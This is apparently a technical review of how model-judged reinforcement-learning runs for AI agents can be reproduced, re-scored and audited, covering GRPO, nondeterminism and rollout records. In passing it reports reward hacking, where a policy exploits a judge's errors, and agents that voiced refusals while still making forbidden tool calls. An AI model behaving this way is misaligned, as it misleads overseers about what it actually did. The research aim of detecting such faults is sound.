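# Reproducing and auditing agent training runs that are scored by a model judge

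## How a model judge trains an agent, and what the run leaves behind

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and a training program changes the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to train AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns by writing messages, searching or calling other software. A few lines of code can compute the reward for some tasks, but for many others developers use a second language model, called the judge, to score the attempts. The judge is often a commercial model that developers access over the internet and cannot copy or inspect.

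Training runs scored by a model judge are hard for outsiders to check. A sceptical reader might want to rerun the training, review what the agent did, or assess whether the judge scored it sensibly, and each of these requires different material from the developer. Researchers disagree about how much of that material developers should release. To make the disagreement easier to follow, this section describes one round of training and the files it produces.

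### One iteration, from attempt to update

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a mathematics model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for agents. The model being trained is called the policy, and one update of its weights is called an iteration.

An iteration begins with a batch of tasks. The policy attempts each task several times, and the record of one attempt is a rollout. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small model to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool. In each rollout, the policy generates text until it completes a search query. Generation then stops while the program runs the search and appends the five passages it returns to the text, and the policy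 continues. The rollout ends when the policy writes an answer or reaches a limit of ten turns or 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Each question gets five rollouts, which differ because the program samples the policy's words at random.

Next, the training program sends each rollout, or only its final answer, to the judge, which returns a score, sometimes with written reasons. Many judges work from a reference answer. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of twelve judges, prints its prompt in full. The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and an instruction to output only a number between 0 and 1. If the output contains no number, the program records 0.5. Other judges have no reference answer. In *PIPer* (2025), Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues trained a model to write scripts that install the software a code repository needs. Their judge, OpenAI's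 GPT-4.1, received the script and a description of the repository, and predicted whether the script would finish without an error and how many imports would remain unresolved.

A formula then turns the verdict into a reward. For the search agents in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025), the reward is 1 if the judge finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Kovrigin and colleagues gave −1 for an empty script, 0 for a predicted error, and otherwise 1 minus 0.01 for each predicted import problem, but never less than 0. With a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the program adds up the weights of those it meets. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides that sum by the total of the positive weights, so an answer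 that meets criteria worth 5 and 3 and misses one worth 2 earns 0.8.

GRPO does not use the reward as it stands. It compares each rollout with the other rollouts of the same task:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the program takes the mean and standard deviation over the group. The result, A_i, is the advantage. Suppose a search agent attempts one question four times, and the judge accepts the first two answers and rejects the others. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (Some software divides by three rather than four when it computes the standard deviation, and then the advantages come out at ±0.87. Small choices of this sort are one reason why readers ask for the code.)

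Finally, the program updates the weights. Tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. In the basic version, every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so if the agent ran three useless searches before finding the right answer, GRPO reinforces those searches too. The update skips tool output because the policy did not write it, as in the runs of Jayadas and colleagues and in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a study of safe tool use. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its old value in one update; Jayadas and colleagues set the limit at 20 per cent. The next iteration starts from the changed policy, so its rollouts depend on all the earlier verdicts.

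### Why a model does the scoring, and where its errors go

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts asking for the sum of all primes below 20 with asking for an explanation of opportunity cost. A program can compare the first answer with 77. For the second, there is no single correct text to compare with, and nobody can write a short program that scores clarity or helpfulness. Agents are also hard to score because they act over many steps. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* uses a judge because safe tool use unfolds this way and usually nobody has labelled the correct action at each step.

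Cost is another motive. Kovrigin and colleagues used a judge to predict the outcome of each installation script because this was cheaper than running it. Each script would have needed its own isolated container, and they point to earlier work that ran as many as 512 containers at once. They still used real execution for the final tests.

No step corrects the judge's mistakes before they affect the weights. If the judge wrongly accepts the third answer in the earlier example of four search rollouts, the rewards become 1, 1, 1, 0, and all four advantages change, to +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73. The update now reinforces the wrong answer as much as each of the two right ones, whose advantages shrink by over two fifths. The fourth rollout receives a much larger penalty than before.

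If a judge scores every rollout in a group 0.2 too low, the group's mean also falls by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. Errors are harmful when they favour one rollout over another for a bad reason, especially if the policy can learn to produce more of what the judge wrongly rewards (reward hacking). A judge can also do harm by failing to check something that matters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a policy trained against a judge of general helpfulness. On tasks that called for output in English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 per cent, and the model often copied the Indic source text instead. The length of the model's hidden reasoning also drifted, because the judge never saw it.

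The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues trained the same policies with a judge that answered true or false on each criterion and with one that gave a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings led to the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were not consistently more accurate. The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. When all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. The judge's prompt is therefore as much a setting of the run as the learning rate, and the judge's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how good the trained policy will be.

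*LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning uses the judge's final score and discards its written analysis. The analysis has no effect on the weights beyond that of the score. It is kept only if someone chose to save it, although it may be the best evidence of why a rollout earned its reward.

### Two things called "reference"

A reference answer is a correct or exemplary answer that the judge compares with the agent's output. A reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of training. The original GRPO formula subtracts a penalty that grows as the trained policy drifts from this copy. In one run, Jayadas and colleagues use both reference answers for scoring and a frozen reference policy for the penalty.

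Many runs no longer use the frozen copy. *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for part of the open-source training library TRL, gives the penalty's default as zero, and at that setting the library never loads a reference policy. A reader who finds a field named "reference" in a released file should therefore check which of the two it holds.

### What the run leaves behind

A finished run can leave the following material.

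| Material | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training code | See how the program turned verdicts into rewards and updates, including what it did when a judge call failed. |
| Configuration (random seeds, learning rate, rollouts per task) | Start a new run with the same settings, or compare two runs setting by setting. |
| Task data, with any reference answers | Put the same tasks to another agent, and check whether the reference answers are right. |
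| Judge prompt and rubric | Find out what the judge had instructions to reward, and give the same instructions to another judge. |
| Environment (tools, search index, simulated users) | Let a policy act under the same conditions. |
| Checkpoints (saved weights) | Test the policy on new tasks at several stages of its training. |
| Summary curves | Follow the average reward and notice a sudden jump or collapse. |
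| Rollouts and verdicts | Examine single attempts, compare each with its score, and score them again. |

The way a training program handles failed judge calls affects the advantages it computes. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) found in *Rollout Cards* that the training library Verifiers converts an error in the reward function into a reward of zero, while TRL marks a missing reward as missing before it computes advantages. Suppose three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 and the judge call for the fourth fails. If the failed call counts as zero, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the policy learns to avoid what it did in the fourth rollout, even though the judge never scored it. If the program leaves that rollout out of the group, the other three get advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41.

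Developers do not automatically keep everything in the table. According to Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, the documentation of a commercial training service, each run saves its configuration, a list of checkpoints, any local changes to the code, one line of metrics per iteration and a short summary of every rollout with its rewards. By default, the run saves full transcripts with grading details for only four groups of rollouts, in a separate file. TRL logs the mean and spread of the reward and the length of the outputs, but does not log the outputs themselves by default. Developers can log reference answers by adding code to the reward function. Those who kept the default settings may have no full record to hand over, even if they are willing to do so.

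Developers often publish even less. Lambert lists 26 technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. Of these, 24 came with open weights and 10 with open data, though two of those 10 released only most of their data. The list has no column for rollouts or verdicts.

### Re-execution, re-scoring and replication

People who ask for a "reproducible" run can mean any of three activities, and the four search rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 are enough to show how they differ.

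Re-execution means running the same training again, aiming for the same numbers. The reader starts from the same weights, seeds and settings and hopes to see the same four rollouts and four verdicts. This requires nearly everything in the table, plus a judge that still behaves as it did in the original run, which a commercial provider may not offer.

The reader can re-score the four stored rollouts without running the policy, using either the original judge or a different one. If a second judge returns 1, 0, 0, 0, the two judges disagree about the second rollout, and the reader can read that rollout and decide which judge is right.

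Replication tests the same claim with new runs. The claim might be that training against this judge makes the agent answer more questions correctly. A replicator can use fresh seeds or even another model, and the new rollouts need not resemble the old ones. Jayadas and colleagues included a small test of this kind in their study, with three reward rules and three seeds for each. The rule that rewarded only an exact match with the reference answer came last at every seed, although the runs differed in data order and sampled rollouts. This supports the claim better than an exact repeat of one run would, though all nine runs trained the same model.

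Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, make a similar distinction for a benchmark of customer-service agents. They warn that running a task again produces a new interaction, and that a language model may reach different findings even when it scores a stored one again. Only recomputing the tables from saved verdicts gives the same figures every time. Re-scoring can still show how much a result depends on the scoring rules. One agent, which had permission to submit forms itself, passed 0.83 per cent of 120 tasks under the original rules. When the researchers removed the checks that penalised direct submission and scored the same recorded interactions again, its pass rate rose to 18.33 per cent.

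Many papers print an average reward curve, which supports none of the three activities. In an iteration with two tasks and four rollouts each, one run might have rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 on both tasks, while another has 1, 1, 1, 1 on the first task and 0, 0, 0, 0 on the second. Both average 0.5, but the first run has eight non-zero advantages to learn from and the second has none. Someone who re-executes the training could therefore match the curve without matching the run. Re-scoring is impossible because the curve contains no outputs. A replicator would not know what to test, because the curve records the judge's scores but does not show the tasks, the prompt or the quality of the answers.

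Saved scores for individual outputs let a reader check more than a curve does, but they are not enough to reproduce the judge calls. The archive of *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) holds aggregate scores from GPT-4o as an outside judge, and a reader can repeat the paper's analysis from them. But the archive doesn't record the exact snapshot (the fixed version of the model that answered), the sampling settings or the number of retries, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can fully reproduce the calls without a raw log of each one. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of what policies inherit from their judges, saved the configuration and training log of its runs, along with the model's answer to every training and test question, and scripts compute every number in the paper from those files.

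## The view that others must be able to repeat the run or the claim

Many researchers believe a training result has little value until someone else has obtained it too. They think the developer of a judge-scored agent should release whatever another group needs to attempt this. Some require that others be able to re-execute the run, while others accept replication of the claim. Researchers made both demands before language-model agents existed.

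### Seeds, checklists and error bars

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed enough for a significance test to give p = 0.0016, even though only the seeds differed. A paper could have presented one curve as an improvement on the other. Results also depended on the code. Three implementations of the same algorithm, with the same network, ended at average scores of about 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task.

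Joelle Pineau, a co-author of that study, later helped run a reproducibility programme at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It consisted of a code policy, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. For 87 per cent of submissions, authors said on the checklist that they had clearly defined their statistics, yet for 36 per cent they answered that error bars did not apply to their results. The organisers had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved papers.

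One effort to reproduce 255 papers succeeded for 63.5 per cent of them. The rate was 85 per cent when the original authors helped and 4 per cent when they did not reply. Authors who expected success may have been more willing to help, which could explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that papers leave out much of what a second group needs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of five algorithms 100 times on a set of 26 Atari video games. They then drew small samples from those runs to see what a paper with the usual three to ten runs would have reported. The median scores from the small samples were unstable, and one algorithm that had looked worse than a rival in published results was probably better. Reliable medians needed 50 to 100 runs, more than most groups can manage, so Agarwal and colleagues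 recommend reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single score. They add in a footnote that a fixed seed may not control all the randomness in a run, because software on graphics processors (GPUs) can give different results even with the same seed. Anyone who wants to reproduce the exact numbers must therefore control that variation too.

### The strict form: the same run, the same numbers

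The best argument for exact re-execution is that it removes the need to trust the developer, which reading logs cannot do. Suppose a developer releases a checkpoint every hundred iterations. A sceptic can start from one checkpoint, repeat the next hundred iterations and check whether the resulting weights match the next checkpoint bit for bit. A match is very strong evidence that the stated data, code and verdicts produced those weights, because an edited verdict or an undisclosed batch of tasks would almost certainly have led to different ones.

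*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a pretraining run built for such checks. Pretraining is the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The developers released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and software that lets anyone re-run and verify any step, even on an ordinary processor or a consumer graphics card. Because the steps had to be repeatable in this way, the main matrix multiplications ran several times slower than usual. The run had no tools, simulated users or judge.

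Exact repetition also helps developers, because a crash that recurs at the same iteration is much easier to investigate than an intermittent one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives debugging as one reason for making training and inference deterministic.

To make a judge-scored agent run repeatable, the developer must fix the starting weights, the tasks and their order, a seed for every random choice, the version of every library, the type and number of GPUs, and the kernels (small programs that each carry out a single operation on a GPU). The developer must also save an image of each software container, the search index as it was during the run, and a fixed copy of any model that plays a user. The judge must be an open-weight model with a known prompt and sampling settings, running on a server as tightly controlled as the policy's own. A commercial judge does not qualify because the reader cannot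 control the provider's servers.

Developers have met most of these conditions for simpler runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two independent GRPO runs of an 8-billion-parameter model that produced identical curves. At first, only the opening iterations matched. To make the whole run repeat, the developers of SGLang, an inference program, changed settings that would not normally appear in a paper. They went back to an older attention kernel because the newer version did not compute gradients deterministically, made the GPUs combine their results by one fixed method, and switched on deterministic modes in two training libraries.

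### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Setting a seed fixes the random draws, but the results of the arithmetic can still vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this happens.

Computers store most numbers in these models with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. In a demonstration with eight numbers, Thinking Machines Lab obtained 102 different totals by changing only the order.

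A language model calculates the probability of each token from a very large number of such sums. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave identical bits every time. So the common explanation for varying outputs, that a GPU's many cores finish in a different order each time, is mostly wrong for text generation.

A server processes requests together in batches of varying size, and the best way to divide the work depends on that size. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits long sums among several cores and then adds the partial results. The grouping of the additions, and therefore the last digits of every probability, depends on which other requests are in the batch.

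Differences in the last digits of a model's calculations usually don't change its output, but they can when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The lab set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0, so the program always took the most probable token. The 1,000 answers still contained 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

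Batches vary even on a private training cluster with no outside users. Rollouts differ in length, and an agent's next request arrives only after a tool returns its result, which may take longer on one day than on another. If a different batch changes one token, the agent may send a different search query, retrieve different passages and give a different answer. If that changes even one of the judge's verdicts, the advantages of the whole group change, and the original run and the repeat train different policies from the next update onwards.

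### What determinism costs

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem by adding the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS brought the average slowdown to about 34 per cent but still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. Its release also added a sampler that computes its random noise from each request's seed, because the usual sampler could draw different tokens when the batch changed.

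Later work has removed most of the slowdown from deterministic inference. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Variation returns because the software chooses kernels and their settings according to batch size. Their system fixes the few values that determine this choice, tuning them in advance for the expected traffic. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular inference programs. For each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, 512 sampled rollouts repeated bit for bit in different batches.

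In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues instead let the fast kernels run, then check the resulting tokens and redo those that differ. An operator can then limit the overhead of determinism to selected requests. Exact re-execution of a training run requires determinism on every request, and in that case Xin and colleagues measured response times with LLM-42 about four to five times as long as with their own method.

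Overhead is therefore a much weaker objection to the strict form than it was in 2025, at least for models that developers run themselves. Repeating a run on a different hardware setup remains harder. Xin and colleagues guarantee identical results only within one deployment, so a reader with different GPUs, or the same GPUs divided differently, may get different numbers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses the second case with kernels that add numbers in the same order however many GPUs share the work. The rollouts that Xin and colleagues repeated were answers to school mathematics problems, not agent runs, and they name agent training as their next target.

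### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most training systems run the policy in two separate programs. The sampler generates the rollouts, and the trainer recomputes the probability of each token to update the weights. Given the same weights and tokens, both programs should compute the same probability, but they usually do not, because each divides its sums in the way that suits its own work.

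For a token t, the mismatch is

δ_t = log p_trainer − log p_sampler

If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer computes 0.48, their ratio is 0.96 when it should be 1. This matters because GRPO uses this kind of ratio to measure how far the policy has moved since it produced the rollout. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that the typical mismatch was 65 to 96 per cent as large as the typical change from one update of the weights, when compared at equal levels of uncertainty about the next token.

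The errors are also biased, because the sampler more often draws tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does. The trainer's probability for the drawn tokens is therefore lower on average. Small differences compound over a long rollout. If the trainer's probability is 0.999 times the sampler's on each of 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.37 times the sampler's for the whole rollout.

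This mismatch can make training fail. In a run by Zhu and colleagues, a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3 to 2.2 per cent by iteration 300, while a run with the same recipe and no mismatch kept improving. Xin and colleagues saw a smaller model's accuracy on the same competition fall from 29.2 to 8.5 per cent, and Thinking Machines Lab saw the reward collapse on a third model. In both cases, the run with matching bits stayed stable. Each comparison rests on very few runs, but three groups with different models and software found the same pattern. Thinking Machines Lab avoided the collapse by reweighting tokens to correct for the mismatch, but a similar correction did not stop Zhu and colleagues' run from failing.

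The slowdown has shrunk here too. Zhu and colleagues measured that forcing both programs to add in the same order can reduce training speed by up to 91 per cent. Their own system lets each program keep its usual way of dividing the work. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, so there are no partial results to add. Elsewhere, the system converts partial results to integers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order. An iteration then takes 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as usual.

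Matching the sampler to the trainer does not make a run repeatable, since unseeded sampling would still give new rollouts each time. But if the reward in a judge-scored run suddenly collapses, someone trying to repeat it may blame the judge when the cause was a mismatch from rounding errors. To tell which, they need the exact tokens and the probabilities that both the sampler and the trainer gave them. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists retokenization among the causes of mismatch. If the sampler passes on plain text, the trainer may split it into different tokens. Passing on the token IDs avoids this, but a log that keeps only readable text does not preserve them.

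### The looser form: new runs, the same claim

Most readers want to know whether training against a certain judge makes agents better, and they don't need another group's exact numbers. If the effect appears at only one seed on one cluster, the training does not make agents better in general. New runs test this directly, and they can be done even if the original seed is missing or the GPU is different.

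Scores vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so a replicator has to know by how much. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation for coding agents. They tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands) and two temperatures. They ran each configuration ten times on 500 real software problems, for 60,000 attempts in all. Automated tests decided whether each attempt had succeeded.

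Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where one model's ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 per cent in all five.

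These figures make many published gains look doubtful. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a reported gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7, and chance would then be an unlikely explanation for the same gain. The spread in this experiment comes only from testing finished models with fixed tests. Training adds more variation, and a model judge may add further variation.

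Results can vary between training runs by more than the error bars that papers usually print. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and testing it at temperature 0. The variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. For agents, the published evidence comes mostly from experiments with three seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates of 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 per cent for an agent that learned from final outcomes alone. A competing method scored 20.8 points higher on familiar kinds of task and 5.0 points higher on unfamiliar ones, and its worst seed beat the outcome-only agent's best on both. In *DAGent* (2026), a study of research agents, the standard deviation over three seeds stayed below 1.6 points and no seed reversed the ranking of the two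 methods.

Three seeds are enough to support a gain of 20 points but are a poor basis for a gain of 2, partly because a few runs may agree by accident. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, compared 3 seeds with 20. On two tasks the uncertainty range was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three had happened to give similar results.

### What happens when people and agents try

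*Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* is a running log of attempts to reproduce open recipes for training agents. The rewards came from programs such as unit tests or exact-match checks, so these recipes should be easier to repeat than ones scored by a model judge.

| Recipe | What the attempt achieved | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals (command-line tasks) | Success on held-out tasks rose from about 15.5 to 51 per cent | 138 of 2,492 task containers failed to build |
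| Search-R1 (questions with a search tool) | A clean, rising curve | A bug let the policy write past the end of its turn |
| tau-bench (retail customer service) | Success rose from 73.9 to 79.1 per cent in the first few iterations, then the team paused the run | The simulated customer was an outside model, and each iteration took about 20 minutes |
| Echo (command-line tasks) | The baseline rose from 25.4 to 30.8 per cent; Echo's own method crashed at iteration 23 | The original developers had not published 6,170 of their 8,770 tasks |
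| Polar (software repair) | The reward oscillated and the team gave up | Agents hung and memory ran out; the team had 293 tasks where the paper used 4,500 |
| slime's coding agent | The team never trained it | The recipe needs an outside sandbox service and comes without training data |

The successful attempts support the looser form of the view. The Endless Terminals run used fewer tasks than the original, yet success on held-out tasks roughly tripled, far more than seed noise could plausibly explain. The failures came from missing tasks, unreliable infrastructure and services outside the team's control; no recipe failed because its underlying idea was clearly wrong. The tau-bench attempt is the closest to a judge-scored run because it depended at every turn on a commercial model, which the team could not speed up by adding local hardware.

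Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, put the same question to AI agents on a larger scale. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and set in advance, for each paper, one number to reproduce, a tolerance and a limit on GPU time. Four agents tried each paper once. A separate model then graded the evidence each agent left behind, without relying on the agent's own report, and could recompute scores from saved outputs. Its verdicts on success agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

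The agents reproduced the number in 73 of 400 attempts. Success depended heavily on what the original researchers had released:

| Released material | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run or test the finished model | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code as well | 15% |

Only the middle row resembles repeating a training run, since an agent that already has the weights need not train anything. The rates partly reflect the agents' mistakes, and stronger agents would presumably do better. Failed attempts used an average of only 29 per cent of their budget, and in 63 attempts the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. A failure in this test is therefore weak evidence against the original paper. The difference between the rows is better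 evidence about the value of releasing materials, although papers that come with code and weights may also be easier to reproduce for other reasons. To limit costs, Salunkhe and colleagues excluded every paper that depended on a paid outside interface, so the benchmark could not have included training scored by a commercial judge.

### Faults that survive repetition

Pineau and colleagues record the old objection to sharing code that whoever reruns it also repeats its mistakes. They answer that code still makes a result much easier to check. The objection has more force when the mistake lies in the reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. An exact rerun would show the same climb. The bug in the Search-R1 recipe would also have survived a rerun. The policy kept writing after it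 had closed its search query, and the program trained it on the surplus text without crashing, while the curve rose.

Exact repetition doesn't remove the role of luck, because it repeats the same random draw. Suppose a developer reruns a fully deterministic run with one word changed in the judge's prompt, and the final agent scores 2 points higher. The new word may have helped, or it may have flipped a single early verdict and changed the rest of training in a way that happened to raise the score. The developer can tell which only by running more seeds. A failed repeat is also hard to interpret, because either an altered log or a different GPU driver can produce mismatched numbers.

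Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't reveal the judge's consistent errors, because every run learns from the same judge. For example, a test might contain 100 customer requests, ten of them about refunds, and be scored by a judge that accepts any reply about a refund. If an agent handles 60 of the other 90 requests correctly and gets every refund wrong, its true score is 60 per cent, but the judge reports about 70 at each seed. Twenty seeds would give a narrow range around 70. Agarwal and colleagues' ranges cover random variation in training, but not an error the judge makes in every run.

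A replicator can catch such a fault by changing the judge as well as the seed, or by testing the finished agents without a judge, as Kovrigin and colleagues did by running their installation scripts. But an average over all 100 requests shows only that 10 points were lost. Someone has to read the individual replies and the verdicts on them to find out that the points were lost on refund requests.

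## The view that the full record of the run should be published

Outsiders can read an agent's replies and the judge's verdicts only if the developer kept and released them. Some researchers conclude that developers should publish the whole record of a run, including every rollout, every verdict and the rules that turned verdicts into rewards. Others could then study the run without repeating it.

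### The record instead of the score

Masters and colleagues make this case most fully in *Rollout Cards*. They propose that researchers treat the rollout record, rather than the reported score, as the unit of reproducibility. Rollouts can't be recovered from a score, so anyone who wants to re-score a run needs the record itself.

Replacing lost rollouts is expensive. Another group must rebuild the original setup, whose model endpoints, tool interfaces and library defaults may have changed, and then pay to run the agents again. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold each year. They add that researchers often learn which questions matter only after watching systems fail, and that by then earlier groups have thrown away the records needed to answer them.

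In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, the researchers found a new question of this kind in the saved records of the judge-trained runs. They noticed in the training data that the judges rejected answers naming the capitals of former states. They wrote test questions about such capitals, with an answer list, before running any model or judge on them, and then used the questions to test several other judges.

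### What 50 code repositories do with failures

Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 public repositories, as it stood in April 2026, to see how much current practice hides. The sample included agent benchmarks, evaluation libraries and 15 reinforcement learning frameworks. They checked what each program does when a model call fails, a judge's output cannot be parsed, or an attempt ends early.

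None of the 50 shows the number of failed, errored or skipped rollouts beside the headline score. In 11 cases the code silently absorbs serious failures into the score. In 31 it drops failures without a visible count, and in 9 it logs them somewhere else. (The cases add up to 51 because one library treats two of its tests differently.)

MT-Bench, a test in which a model judges chat answers, is a typical case. When the program finds no readable rating in the judge's output, it records −1 and later removes those rows before computing the average. If one model's answers lead to unreadable ratings more often than a rival's, its average covers fewer answers, perhaps only the easier ones, and readers can't tell this from the published number. The code of ToolBench, a tool-use project, has a fault that affects training. It randomly marks some abandoned attempts as valid, and a later program trains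 a model on everything marked valid.

The audit is evidence about what readers can know, but it does not measure how wrong the published scores are. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category rather than at random, and they examined how the code handles failures without measuring how often failures occurred in any particular paper.

They also collected 37 cases in which two conventions give different values for a task-success rate (22 cases), a cost or token count (9) or a running time (6). In one case, a 65-billion-parameter model with the same weights scored 63.7 on a knowledge test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. Only five of the 37 cases apply two conventions to exactly the same output or call. Another 13 are weaker evidence because they compare the same model and workload across separate runs or reports, where something besides the convention may have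 changed.

### Two kinds of reuse

Other researchers can use published rollouts to investigate new questions. The file released with GAP, a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, labels the agent's written answer and its tool calls separately. Among 4,855 samples whose text was safe, Masters and colleagues counted 1,002 (20.6 per cent) with unsafe tool calls, all of which would have passed if scored on the text alone. In 997 of these, the agent visibly refused the harmful request but still made a forbidden call.

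This is a good argument for keeping both labels, but a weaker argument that published records lead to surprise discoveries, because Cartagena and Teixeira, who built GAP, had already stated in their paper's title that text safety does not transfer to tool calls. MAESTRO, a test suite for teams of agents, may be a better example. It originally scored task success. In the released records, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586. More discussion among the agents was associated with more failure, although hard tasks could have caused both.

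Readers can also score the same rollouts by a different rule. For tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, one grader checks whether the shop's database ends in the right state, and another compares the agent's tool calls with the expected ones. An agent that reaches the right state by an unexpected route can pass the first check and fail the second. Changing only the grader moved scores by up to 16.9 percentage points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

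The effect was much smaller on simpler tests. Independent scoring programs differed by 0.6 points on short coding problems and by 1.0 on multiple-choice science questions. On BrowseComp, a test of web research with short answers, four graders differed by up to 4.17 points and disagreed on 274 of 5,064 answers. The largest gap, 20.9 points on the machine-learning benchmark MLE-Bench, arose because one rule counted any submission better than the median and the other counted only gold medals. A paper that names its rule would not mislead readers. The tau-bench result matters more because both graders are meant to measure whether the agent did its job.

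Masters and colleagues chose their examples from a wider search, and most of the public releases they considered contained only final outputs. The examples show that old rollouts can yield new findings, but not how often they will.

### Views, reporting rules and drops manifests

The proposed remedy is the rollout card, a bundle of files that contains the record and documents each score computed from it. An invented example helps explain its terms. An agent attempts eight refund requests. It handles five correctly and two wrongly, and one attempt times out.

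A **view** is the part of the record that an analysis reads. Someone computing a success rate might read only the final outcome of each attempt and ignore the tool calls and their timing. A **reporting rule** is the procedure that turns the view into a score. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, of which five succeed and one times out. If the rule counts the timeout as a failure, the success rate is 5 of 8, or 62.5 per cent. If the rule excludes the timeout, the rate is 5 of 7, or 71.4 per cent. A **drops manifest** lists what the analysis did not use, which in the second case is the attempt that timed out and every unread field. A reader who has all three can also compute the score under the other rule.

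The reference software automatically records which fields and rows each scoring script reads. It cannot determine what leaving out the rest means for other analyses, so researchers must declare this themselves. A careless or dishonest developer can still leave things out. Masters and colleagues accept that a card does not prevent selective reporting and claim only that it makes disagreements easier to trace.

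### What carries over to training

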